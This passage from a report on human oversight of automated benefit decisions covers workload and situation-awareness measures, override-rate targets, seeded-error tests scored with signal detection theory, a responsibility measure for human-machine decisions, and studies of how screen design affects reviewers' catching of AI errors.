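The usual instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. NASA developed it over three years, through more than 40 laboratory, simulation and in-flight experiments. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. The overall score is a weighted average of these six ratings. To set the weights, people compare the six factors in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls NASA-TLX the de facto method for asking people how hard a task was, and reports its use in hospitals, control rooms and classrooms.

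The TLX's popularity doesn't prove its quality, however. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. The rating covers how NASA built the questionnaire, not how well its scores predict performance.

Scores on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate their own workload and performance, are probably poor predictors of how well an overseer catches errors. A caseworker who confirms every refusal without reading the file will report a light workload, but so will an expert with easy files. Their ratings of their own performance won't distinguish them either, because caseworkers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. A very high workload score is a fair warning that a caseworker will miss errors, but a low score doesn't show that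 she is catching them. NASA-TLX is more useful for comparing two versions of the same job, such as working with an old screen and with a new one.

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The best-known test of it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed in the 1980s for pilots in simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot where the nearest aircraft is, whether it is a threat and where it will be in a minute. The score depends on how many answers match the simulator's record. Feeling well informed doesn't raise the score, which is a large advantage over asking people how aware they are.

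In the benefits office, SAGAT would suit the analyst watching a dashboard more than the caseworker with a single file. A colleague could cover the analyst's screen and ask which group's refusals have risen this week, whether the link to the tax records is working, and what will happen at six o'clock if nobody intervenes. The answers are relevant to handover because Gaube and colleagues hold that a person needs sufficient situation awareness to take control safely.

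Researchers disagree about how closely SAGAT scores track performance. A close match would be surprising, because the analyst may know exactly what is wrong but lack the authority to stop the letters. A caseworker may also forget a claimant's income when her screen goes blank but still know where to look it up.

Trust questionnaires ask people how much they agree with statements about a system. Schemmer and colleagues used four, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support", each rated on a seven-point scale. Answers like these predict whether people follow advice, but only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI correlated at 0.43 with how often people took its recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people.

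How often people follow an AI's advice is a different measure from how often they follow it when it is right. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and half of them also saw the words behind the AI's advice highlighted. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlighting and 30% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45, so a manager who had only the questionnaires would have concluded that the highlighting made no difference.

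High trust may even accompany less checking. *Enhancing Understanding* also reports that people who used the underlying evidence more tended to score lower on the trust scale, while those who used the AI's explanations more tended to score higher. The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Still, an office might count rising trust as a success when its caseworkers have stopped opening payslips.

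### Conditions

Conditions are what the overseer needs before she can do the job: training, authority, time and access to evidence. An office can learn much about these from policies, rotas and interviews, but testing them directly is better. To check authority, someone can override a test claim and see whether the payment changes. To check access, a caseworker can try to find the payslips from her own screen. To check time, the office can compare the hours on her rota with the hours that proper checks would take. Training is harder to check because attendance records show only who attended, and a short test on real files would show more.

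The conditions for oversight are misleading indicators when an office checks them only on paper. Poland's client advisors, for example, were formally allowed to override the algorithm, but that didn't show whether they could do so in practice. Even when the conditions are real, they don't show how many errors a caseworker catches.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Override quotas are an example. Reviewer A, from the table in the first section, fixed 30 of the software's 60 errors in 1,000 claims and overturned 5 sound recommendations, which gives her an override rate of 3.5%. Her manager knows that the software is wrong 6% of the time, so he suspects her of rubber-stamping and requires a rate of 6%.

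She now has to find 25 more claims to override. She has already rejected every recommendation that looked wrong to her, and only 30 of the remaining 965 are wrong. If she picks at random, she will probably fix one more error and overturn 24 sound recommendations. The manager's chart will show that she is meeting her target, but about 58 decisions will be wrong, nearly as many as with no reviewer.

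In practice she would probably choose overrides that hardly matter, such as moving a start date by one day, so the quota would do little harm but no good. Either way, the manager could no longer use the override rate to judge how carefully she checks. A cap on overrides would do similar damage, because she would let doubtful refusals through once she reached it.

Most other indicators can be gamed in the same way. Staff can meet a minimum review time by leaving files open, and an office can reduce successful appeals by making the appeal form longer. A team that has to shorten its detection delay can stop looking for old faults. If bonuses depend on the two reliance measures, a caseworker can look at the software's answer early and enter it as her own first judgement, which turns a disagreement into an agreement and removes the claim from the calculation. Targets can also do harm without anyone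 being dishonest, as the volume targets under Robodebt did.

An office can reduce the problem by keeping the override rate out of staff appraisals and using it only as a reason to look at a sample of decisions. It can also pair indicators so that gaming one lowers the other. A caseworker who always switches to the software's answer gets a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, so she can't raise both without telling good advice from bad. Rechecked samples are harder to game if the reviewers don't know which claims will be in them and their manager doesn't do the rechecking.

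### Matching indicators to the aims of oversight

An office that mainly needs people to take over when the software fails should choose different indicators from one that relies on people to catch the software's errors. Synergy is the hardest aim to measure, because the office has to know how well the software and the caseworker would each have done alone. The software's log and the caseworker's first judgements can show this, but only for claims whose correct answer somebody has established independently.

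| Indicator | Aim it bears on most | Needs known correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors let through | Error detection | Yes |
| Harm with and without oversight | Error detection; synergy if the caseworker alone is also measured | Yes |
| Successful appeals | Error detection, for wrongful refusals only | No, the appeal supplies them |
| Override rate | Error detection, weakly | No |
| Review time | Error detection, when very short | No |
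| Escalations | Handover | No |
| Detection delay | Error detection | No, but somebody must have found the harm |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Synergy | Yes, and a judgement made before seeing the output |
| NASA-TLX | Handover and error detection, as a warning of overload | No |
| SAGAT | Handover | Yes, about the situation at the moment of the freeze |
| Trust questionnaires | Synergy, weakly | No |
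| Training, authority, time, access to evidence | All three, as minimum requirements | No, except for tests of skill |

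## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The most informative indicators require cases whose correct answer is already known, which are rare in everyday work. An office can create them by placing recommendations it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, among a caseworker's files and counting how many she rejects. It also has to measure how often she rejects sound recommendations, because someone who rejects every recommendation will catch every error.

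### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory combines the two counts. It comes from perception research, where a listener has to say whether there was a faint tone or only noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to human oversight, with the system's error in place of the tone. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used it to measure how well people checked information that an AI had extracted.

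The theory assumes that reading a file leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion about the recommendation. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but a sound refusal may look odd because the claimant has an unusual job, and a wrong one may look ordinary. On a graph, her suspicion would form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for wrong recommendations further to the right. She rejects a recommendation when her suspicion passes a threshold.

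Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). If d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell wrong recommendations from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. If c is positive, she needs more evidence of error than at that midpoint to reject a recommendation, and if it is negative, she needs less.

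Nobody can observe her suspicion directly, but the office can calculate both numbers from her hit rate (the share of wrong recommendations she rejects) and her false-alarm rate (the share of sound ones she rejects). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

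The value z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In most spreadsheets the function is NORM.S.INV.

The formulas break down when a rate is 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the common remedy of adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. A reviewer who catches all 50 errors then has a hit rate of 50.5/51, or 99%, and a z of about 2.3.

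### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and two reviewers (not those in the earlier table) each check all 1,000. A missed error causes 10 units of harm, a wrongly rejected recommendation causes 1, and an error that a reviewer catches is corrected and causes none.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
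| Sound recommendations rejected | 38 of 950 | 63 of 950 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Cost of missed errors | 200 | 450 |
| Cost of false alarms | 38 | 63 |
| Total cost | 238 | 513 |

Without review, the 50 errors would cause a loss of 500. Reviewer A cuts that loss by more than half, while Reviewer B leaves claimants slightly worse off than they would be with no review. A manager who looked only at override rates couldn't tell the two reviewers apart.

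For Reviewer A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.04) is −1.75. Her threshold lies 1.75 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for sound recommendations, which is why only 4% of them exceed it, and 0.25 below the centre of the curve for wrong ones. The centres are therefore 2.0 apart, which is the difference between the two z values. The point halfway between the centres is 1.0 above the centre for sound recommendations, so her threshold is 0.75 beyond it.

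Reviewer B's curves almost coincide. She caught five errors, and she would have caught three or four on average if she had picked 68 claims at random. She and Reviewer A override equally often, although her higher c might suggest that she is more reluctant to reject. Each reviewer's c is measured from the halfway point between that reviewer's own two curves, so it is a poor way to compare people whose sensitivity differs a lot.

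The verdict on Reviewer B depends on the weights assigned to missed errors and false alarms. If a missed error had a weight of 13 instead of 10, the five errors she catches would count for 65, just more than the 63 for her false alarms. An office should therefore agree on the weights before it sees anyone's results, or it will be tempted to choose weights that justify its existing arrangement.

Reviewer A, too, could do better by changing her threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the formula for the best threshold, which depends on how rare errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. There are 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one, and a false alarm costs a tenth as much as a miss, so she should reject whenever the evidence is at least 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation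 as from a sound one. With her d′ of 2.0, that means a c of about 0.32. She would then catch about 75% of errors, reject about 9% of sound recommendations and lower the total cost to about 212. Her override rate would nearly double, to 12.6%, so a manager who praised her for overriding rarely would be encouraging her to keep a worse threshold.

By the same formula, Reviewer B should reject almost nothing, because her suspicions carry so little information. She needs better evidence or more knowledge of the rules. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) argue that training in what to look for suits people with poor sensitivity to discrimination, while a badly placed threshold needs a different remedy, such as correcting people's beliefs about how common discrimination is.

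A change in the software may also affect sensitivity, the criterion or both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models that review recommendations, describes two possible effects of showing a long chain of reasoning. The display might make errors look convincing, which would lower sensitivity. Or it might give the reviewer more steps to doubt, so that she rejects more sound work but is no worse at telling it from errors. An office that measures only hits could mistake the second effect for an improvement.

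### Building a test with seeded errors

A test file at the benefits office would look like any other, with payslips, a rental contract and a recommendation from the software. The test also needs files with sound recommendations, because without them the office could measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate.

Somebody has to decide the right answer for each file before the test begins. Two experienced colleagues can do this independently, without seeing the software's recommendation. They should have evidence that an ordinary caseworker wouldn't have time to collect, such as a call to the employer. A third colleague can look at the files they disagree on. Some of those files will have no clear answer. The office should leave them out of the score but report how many there were, because leaving them out makes the test easier than the actual job.

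Researchers sometimes solve this problem by teaching people the rule. In the first experiment by Jakob and colleagues, participants learned how a company's scores for its employees translated into pay raises. They had to predict 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly before reviewing 256 decisions, a quarter of which broke the rule, and flagging any they thought might be biased. An office can do something similar for parts of benefit law that work like a formula, such as income limits, but it can hardly do so for a judgement about whether two people live together as a couple.

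The choice of errors largely determines what the test measures. Invented errors tend to be too obvious, like a misplaced decimal point. Real errors found through appeals and rechecked samples are better, as long as the office includes kinds that hardly anyone appeals, such as wrongful grants. It should use them roughly as often as they occur, and add a few that are rare but very harmful. If nothing in a file could reveal the error, missing it is not evidence of how attentive the caseworker was. Such files are still worth including, with a separate score, because they show which errors nobody could catch from the information on the screen.

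Refusals and grants also need separate scores. In experiments by Jakob and colleagues, people were readier to call a decision biased when it denied someone a raise than when it granted one. The difference was mostly in response bias (where they set the threshold for calling a decision biased) and only slightly in sensitivity (how well they told biased decisions from unbiased ones). Caseworkers may likewise question harsh decisions more readily than generous ones, and an average over both would hide this difference.

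The results mean little unless the office compares them with how the software and caseworkers each perform alone. To measure the software alone, the office scores its recommendations as if they had all taken effect. To measure caseworkers alone, it has a separate group decide the same claims without seeing any recommendation, since anyone who has seen a file before may remember it. If this group makes fewer serious mistakes than the reviewers do with the software, the office has a reason to change how it uses the software, even if its reviewers pass the test.

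Both comparisons have to use the error rate of real work. If half the files in a test are wrong, the office has to use the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate to calculate the expected losses for 1,000 ordinary claims, rather than just count her mistakes in the test. Suppose the supplier improves the software so that only 5 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and Reviewer A still catches 60% of errors and rejects 4% of sound recommendations. The losses would be 20 from missed errors and about 40 from false alarms, compared with 50 if nobody reviewed the claims. Her review was well worth having when 5% of recommendations were wrong, but it would now do slightly more harm than good unless she became more reluctant to reject.

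Nothing in the test may affect a claimant. The safest files are copies of closed cases with new names and an identity number that belongs to nobody. The office keeps the list of test files where reviewers can't see it, and blocks the payment and letter systems from processing any number on it. Someone should check this block with a harmless test file before the first seeded error goes in. Each evening, someone should also compare the day's payments and letters against the list. A caseworker may ring the claimant's employer, so the telephone number in the file has to reach someone who knows about the test. Test decisions also have to stay out of the office's statistics and any data the supplier uses to retrain the software.

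Staff should know that the office runs such tests, even if they don't know when. Secret tests would probably give more accurate results for a few weeks, until staff found out about them. Knowing about the tests may make staff more careful than usual, which biases the results but doesn't harm claimants.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, her measured hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. She might ordinarily miss more than half of all errors, or little more than a quarter. If she caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow only to about 50% to 69%. Measuring the rate to within five points either way takes about 370 seeded errors.

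The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because sound recommendations are plentiful. Reviewer A rejected 38 of 950, which gives an interval of about 3% to 5%. Nearly all the uncertainty about her sensitivity therefore comes from the small sample of 50 errors, which leaves her d′ between about 1.7 and 2.3.

Reviewer B's interval, about 4% to 21%, lies far below Reviewer A's, so fifty errors are plenty to tell the two apart, but they are far too few to detect small improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new screen had raised the hit rate from 60% to 70%, the office would need around 350 seeded errors with each screen. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the 50 files are variations on five mistakes, a caseworker who knows about one variation of a mistake will probably catch the others, and the test will provide much less information than 50 independent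 errors would.

If one of the forty files a caseworker reviews each week contains a seeded error, the caseworker would take about a year to review 50 seeded errors. Twenty caseworkers would together review that many in two and a half weeks. In most offices, then, a seeded-error test can measure the review arrangement as a whole well but is a poor measure of any one caseworker, which is another reason to keep its results out of staff appraisals.

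### Why a test full of errors flatters reviewers

The office could collect its 50 errors quickly by making half the test files wrong, but a caseworker who keeps finding errors will expect more of them and reject more readily. According to Douer and Meyer's formula, she would be right to do so. The table shows what an ideal reviewer would do at three error rates if her sensitivity stayed at 2.0 and the costs were the same as before.

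| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.15 | 98% | 56% |
| 5% | 0.32 | 75% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 1.50 | 31% | 0.6% |

The same reviewer, working with equal skill and care, catches 98% of errors in the test and 31% at work. An office that reported the test figure to its minister would overstate the share of errors caught at work by a factor of about three, even if nobody had cheated.

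These numbers come from theory. Real people don't adjust their thresholds so neatly, and someone who gets no feedback may not learn the error rate. But the theory also leaves out boredom, which could lower a caseworker's sensitivity and push her hit rate at work below the figure in the table.

The best remedy is to seed errors sparingly in the ordinary workload. For a caseworker who reviews forty files a week, this is easy if 5% of recommendations are already wrong, because one extra error a week barely changes what she sees. If only 0.5% are wrong, one extra error a week makes errors about six times as common. Seeding one every four weeks would distort her work less, and twenty caseworkers would still produce 50 results in ten weeks. An office that can only run a concentrated test should report d′, a measure of sensitivity, along with the hit rate, because d′ depends less on how many errors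 the test contains.

### How much the person determines

A seeded-error test measures whether reviewers improve decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of the outcome the person determines in the first place. They argue that human control can be meaningful only if the human affects the outcome.

Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain has none. If X is the caseworker's final decision and Y is the software's recommendation, then

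Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about her decision and H(X|Y) is what remains of it once one knows the recommendation. The result lies between 0 and 1. If she always follows the software, anyone who sees the recommendation knows the decision, and her responsibility is 0. If her decisions have no connection with the recommendations, it is 1.

Suppose the software recommends granting 500 of the 1,000 claims and refusing the other 500, and Reviewer A overrides 34 recommendations of each kind. Half her decisions are grants, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, there is a 6.8% chance that she decided otherwise, which leaves about 0.36 bits of uncertainty. Her responsibility is therefore 0.36. Reviewer B also scores 0.36 if she spreads her 68 overrides in the same way.

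Douer and Meyer don't offer their measure as a measure of quality, and a reviewer who halves the harm can get the same score as one who adds to it. Someone who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score a perfect 1. Low scores are more useful. If a caseworker scores 0.01, she is hardly affecting the outcome, and the office shouldn't describe her as the one who decides. She may still be doing her job, since an attentive reviewer of nearly perfect software would score about the same.

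Douer and Meyer also use the model to predict the human's responsibility before anyone builds a system. Their worked example is a weapon system that classifies targets, with a human who can overrule it. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's predicted responsibility falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the human is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, it is close to 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, it is about 60–80% if both are poor and 40–60% if both are good, because the human has more reason to rely on a good machine. The human relies less on the machine when the two weigh mistakes differently, even if the machine is better at the task.

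These predictions rest on the strong assumptions that the human is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and uses information unrelated to the machine's. The last fails whenever the caseworker and the software read the same outdated tax record. Calculating the measure from an office's records requires less, but the process must be stable over time. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, point out that learning and fatigue break this condition, and suggest using only periods in which behaviour has settled.

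The model also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same responsibility, because the same information flows between human and machine in both cases. This seems to contradict Baum and Laux, who hold that approving and vetoing differ in kind. But the model assumes that the human looks at every case and decides. It doesn't cover a caseworker who falls ill for a week, so that every letter goes out because no one is there to veto it.

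Two laboratory experiments gave the model some support. People classified items with the help of systems of varying quality, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with how much the participants contributed and how much they thought they contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

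Entropy can't be calculated for a single past decision because there is no distribution, so the 2023 paper proposes two other measures. One estimates how much the person's own information, rather than the system's, shaped their view of the case. The other assesses how reasonable their action was given everything they knew at the time. An inquiry into a wrongful refusal could consider both, even without the mathematics, before deciding whether to blame the caseworker.

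### From checklist to experiment

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe tests ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether the overseer knows about automation bias and has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can answer these questions in an afternoon, but an office can pass the checklist even if its reviewers miss nine out of ten errors.

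Longer checklists are not an obvious solution. Langer and colleagues note that one could add requirements indefinitely, such as which skills an overseer needs or how many hours she may spend overseeing, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the check.

In some experiments, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Other experiments compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining a recommendation. Both kinds produce direct evidence, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to another office, and they can go out of date when the supplier updates the software or the staff changes.

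Preparing the test takes the benefits office much longer than running it. If reviewing a file takes 12 minutes, caseworkers spend 20 hours on 100 seeded errors. If two experienced colleagues each need half an hour per file to establish the right answer, the answer key takes 100 hours. The office can reuse the key until the files become familiar or the law changes, so the second test takes much less time. A very small organisation may find even this too much, but it could share a set of test files with others that use the same software.

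Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This is sensible, but a follow-up is most needed when everything on the checklist looks fine. It would be better to base the decision on the possible harm. A system that could leave people unable to pay their rent would then get a seeded-error test however good its paperwork is, while one that sorts incoming mail may never need one. Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing an oversight scheme empirically could be the "gold standard" for dealing with automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers will demand anything so costly for every high-risk system.

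Waiting for an official standard is also risky. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that an organisation writes afterwards. An office can avoid this by writing down, before it runs the test, what result would count as failure.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Testing whether reviewers catch unfair outputs requires knowing which outputs are unfair, and there may be no single correct answer. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair as long as each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard.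 The employer may judge from the same figures that the process is fair. A court would apply discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

The employer's objection is reasonable for groups of ten, because chance alone will usually produce a gap of one person. But a larger sample wouldn't settle whether 80% is the right threshold, or whether selection rates are the right thing to compare. If an overseer accepts this result, it isn't clear whether to record a miss or a correct acceptance, so nobody can calculate a hit rate.

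An office can still test reviewers against a standard it chooses and publishes beforehand. For example, it might require that two claimants with the same income, rent and household get the same decision whatever their nationality. The test measures how well reviewers detect violations of that rule. It can't show that the rule is fair, so someone who rejects the rule can reasonably reject the score.

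The other difficulty is that a caseworker who reads one file at a time can't see whether the software treats one group worse than another. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that intuition is poorly suited to detecting automated discrimination, which can be subtle and may not resemble human discrimination.

The files she reviews may even mislead her about which group the software treats worse. Suppose it wrongly refuses 4% of disabled claimants and 2% of others, and one claimant in ten is disabled. Of her forty files a week, four come from disabled people. Even if she recognises every wrongful refusal, she will see one involving a disabled claimant about every six weeks and one involving somebody else about every ten days, so most of the errors she sees will affect people who aren't disabled. An analyst with a quarter's results from a hundred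 such caseworkers would see about 200 wrongful refusals among 5,200 disabled claimants and about 940 among 46,800 others, and could easily see that the first rate is twice the second.

Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to systemic oversight. The office can test this too, by planting a pattern of errors instead of a single case. It could increase the refusals for one group in a copy of last quarter's data, then see whether the analyst notices and how long it takes. The live system doesn't use the copy, so no claimant is at risk.

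Reviewers of single cases can do more if they also see comparable ones. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) regard unequal treatment of similar cases as a warning sign of discrimination, which software can flag and a person must then assess for a good reason. The caseworker might see that the software refused one of two claimants with the same income, and then discover that the refused claimant has savings above the legal limit. A seeded test could include pairs with a good reason for the difference and pairs without one, which would give the office a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for this task as well.

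Claimants can also provide evidence, though they face the same problem as the caseworker. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) observes that someone who suffers harm can't tell whether it is isolated or part of a pattern, and proposes collecting individual reports to reveal patterns. An office that tried this would have to account for who reports, because people too ill to appeal are also unlikely to fill in a report.

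## Designing the reviewer's screen and controls

An office that has measured how many errors its caseworkers miss can try to reduce that number by changing their screens. The design choices below are in the order a caseworker encounters them, from the queue of claims to the button that stops the letters.

### Which cases she sees

When a caseworker has time to check only two claims in five properly, the choice of claims matters a great deal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this choice using records from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer American households buy food. One method ranks cases by their estimated risk of a payment error, and a reviewer searches the riskiest first. Another uses a language model to flag specific discrepancies, such as a recorded wage that doesn't match the payslip. Using risk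 scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags.

Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. In the simulation, a flag takes 5 minutes to check, 80% of flags are real, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check, so each correction takes about 8 minutes. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and, when there is an error, succeeds half the time. If one part in five contained an error, each correction made without flags would take an average of 100 minutes. The advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that a real tool would flag errors this well.

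Flags also miss jobs that claimants never disclosed, because those jobs leave no trace in the file. The records cover only households that received benefits, so the simulation can't show how to find wrongful refusals. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. An office should therefore reserve part of the queue for refusals and for randomly chosen claims without flags. Many of those checks will find no errors, but the office needs them to learn what the flags miss.

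### Whether she judges first

Most systems show the recommendation as soon as the reviewer opens the case. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult questions about SNAP rules. Those without AI got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate got about 76% right. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds on the easier questions, which caseworkers usually got right unaided. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the harder questions, those whose chatbot was always right still got only 65% right, compared with 22% unaided.

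Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation might help, because it gives them an answer of their own to compare it with. It might also make them keep that answer when the recommendation is better. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested for both effects among trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. On those, people who judged first got 53.5% right and copied the misleading answer completely 25.8% of the time, compared with 37.3% and 46.8% for people who saw the recommendation first. With good recommendations, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

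Clinicians who judge first can still make good use of advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images and then saw the AI's answer. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. But the AI was very accurate, and no group saw its answer first, so the study doesn't show that the order made any difference.

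Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. It describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. People often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

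Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A caseworker who resents the extra step can also defeat it by always entering "refuse" and waiting for the software's answer.

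### How the screen shows uncertainty

A confidence score is supposed to direct the reviewer's attention. If the software marks one refusal as 60% certain and another as 98%, she can spend more time on the first. This requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the recommendations marked 60% are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, but also cites medical research in which AI with confidence scores improved diagnoses more than AI without them.

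Even an accurate confidence score helps only if the reviewer does better than the software on cases where the software is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which decisions did not improve because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A caseworker may likewise struggle as much as the software with the case of a seasonal worker who has income in two countries. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that confidence scores can help people adjust their trust but don't by themselves improve joint decisions.

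Showing an AI's uncertainty in finer detail can make review worse. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, apparently without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations between facts made people click fewer links and search the web less, and they may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Hedged wording doesn't solve the problem either. *Referential Uncertainty* describes research in which hedged answers lowered acceptance without raising accuracy.

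Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) were less sure of their decisions and felt some frustration when a forecast included its uncertainty. But their confidence had no significant relation to their performance, so lower confidence alone isn't a good reason to reject an uncertainty display.

The software's uncertainty is probably more useful for deciding which claims get extra time than as a figure on the screen. A message like "latest payslip missing", unlike "71% certain", gives the caseworker something to do. No experiment described here tested that wording.

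### Evidence and explanations

Explanations often just make an AI's answers more convincing, when they should help reviewers find mistakes in its reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result for longer explanations, which made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

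Expertise only partly protects people against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and lay people wrong suggestions about teaching. When the AI showed only a label, tutors made errors 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. When it gave written reasoning instead, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

Showing several AI outputs can also mislead people when the outputs agree. The system in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* combined separate outputs into one recommendation, which was right 75% of the time whether or not the outputs agreed. People who could see that the outputs agreed followed the recommendation more and caught fewer of its errors. If a benefits screen shows two scores that both support refusal, a caseworker may treat them as independent evidence even though both come from the same tax record.

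*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link that opens the payslip at the relevant line probably meets that condition, but three paragraphs about the claimant's circumstances probably don't, because the caseworker still has to find the evidence.

The screen can also present arguments for several answers without recommending one, an approach called evaluative or hypothesis-driven AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal social media posts and chose the legal provision each post violated. One group saw a single suggested provision with a rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third worked unaided.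 When the AI was wrong, people who saw the arguments chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 46% for those who saw a single suggestion, even though the AI gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments. The benefit was greatest when the AI's mistake was plausible and smaller when the wrong provision had nothing to do with the post.

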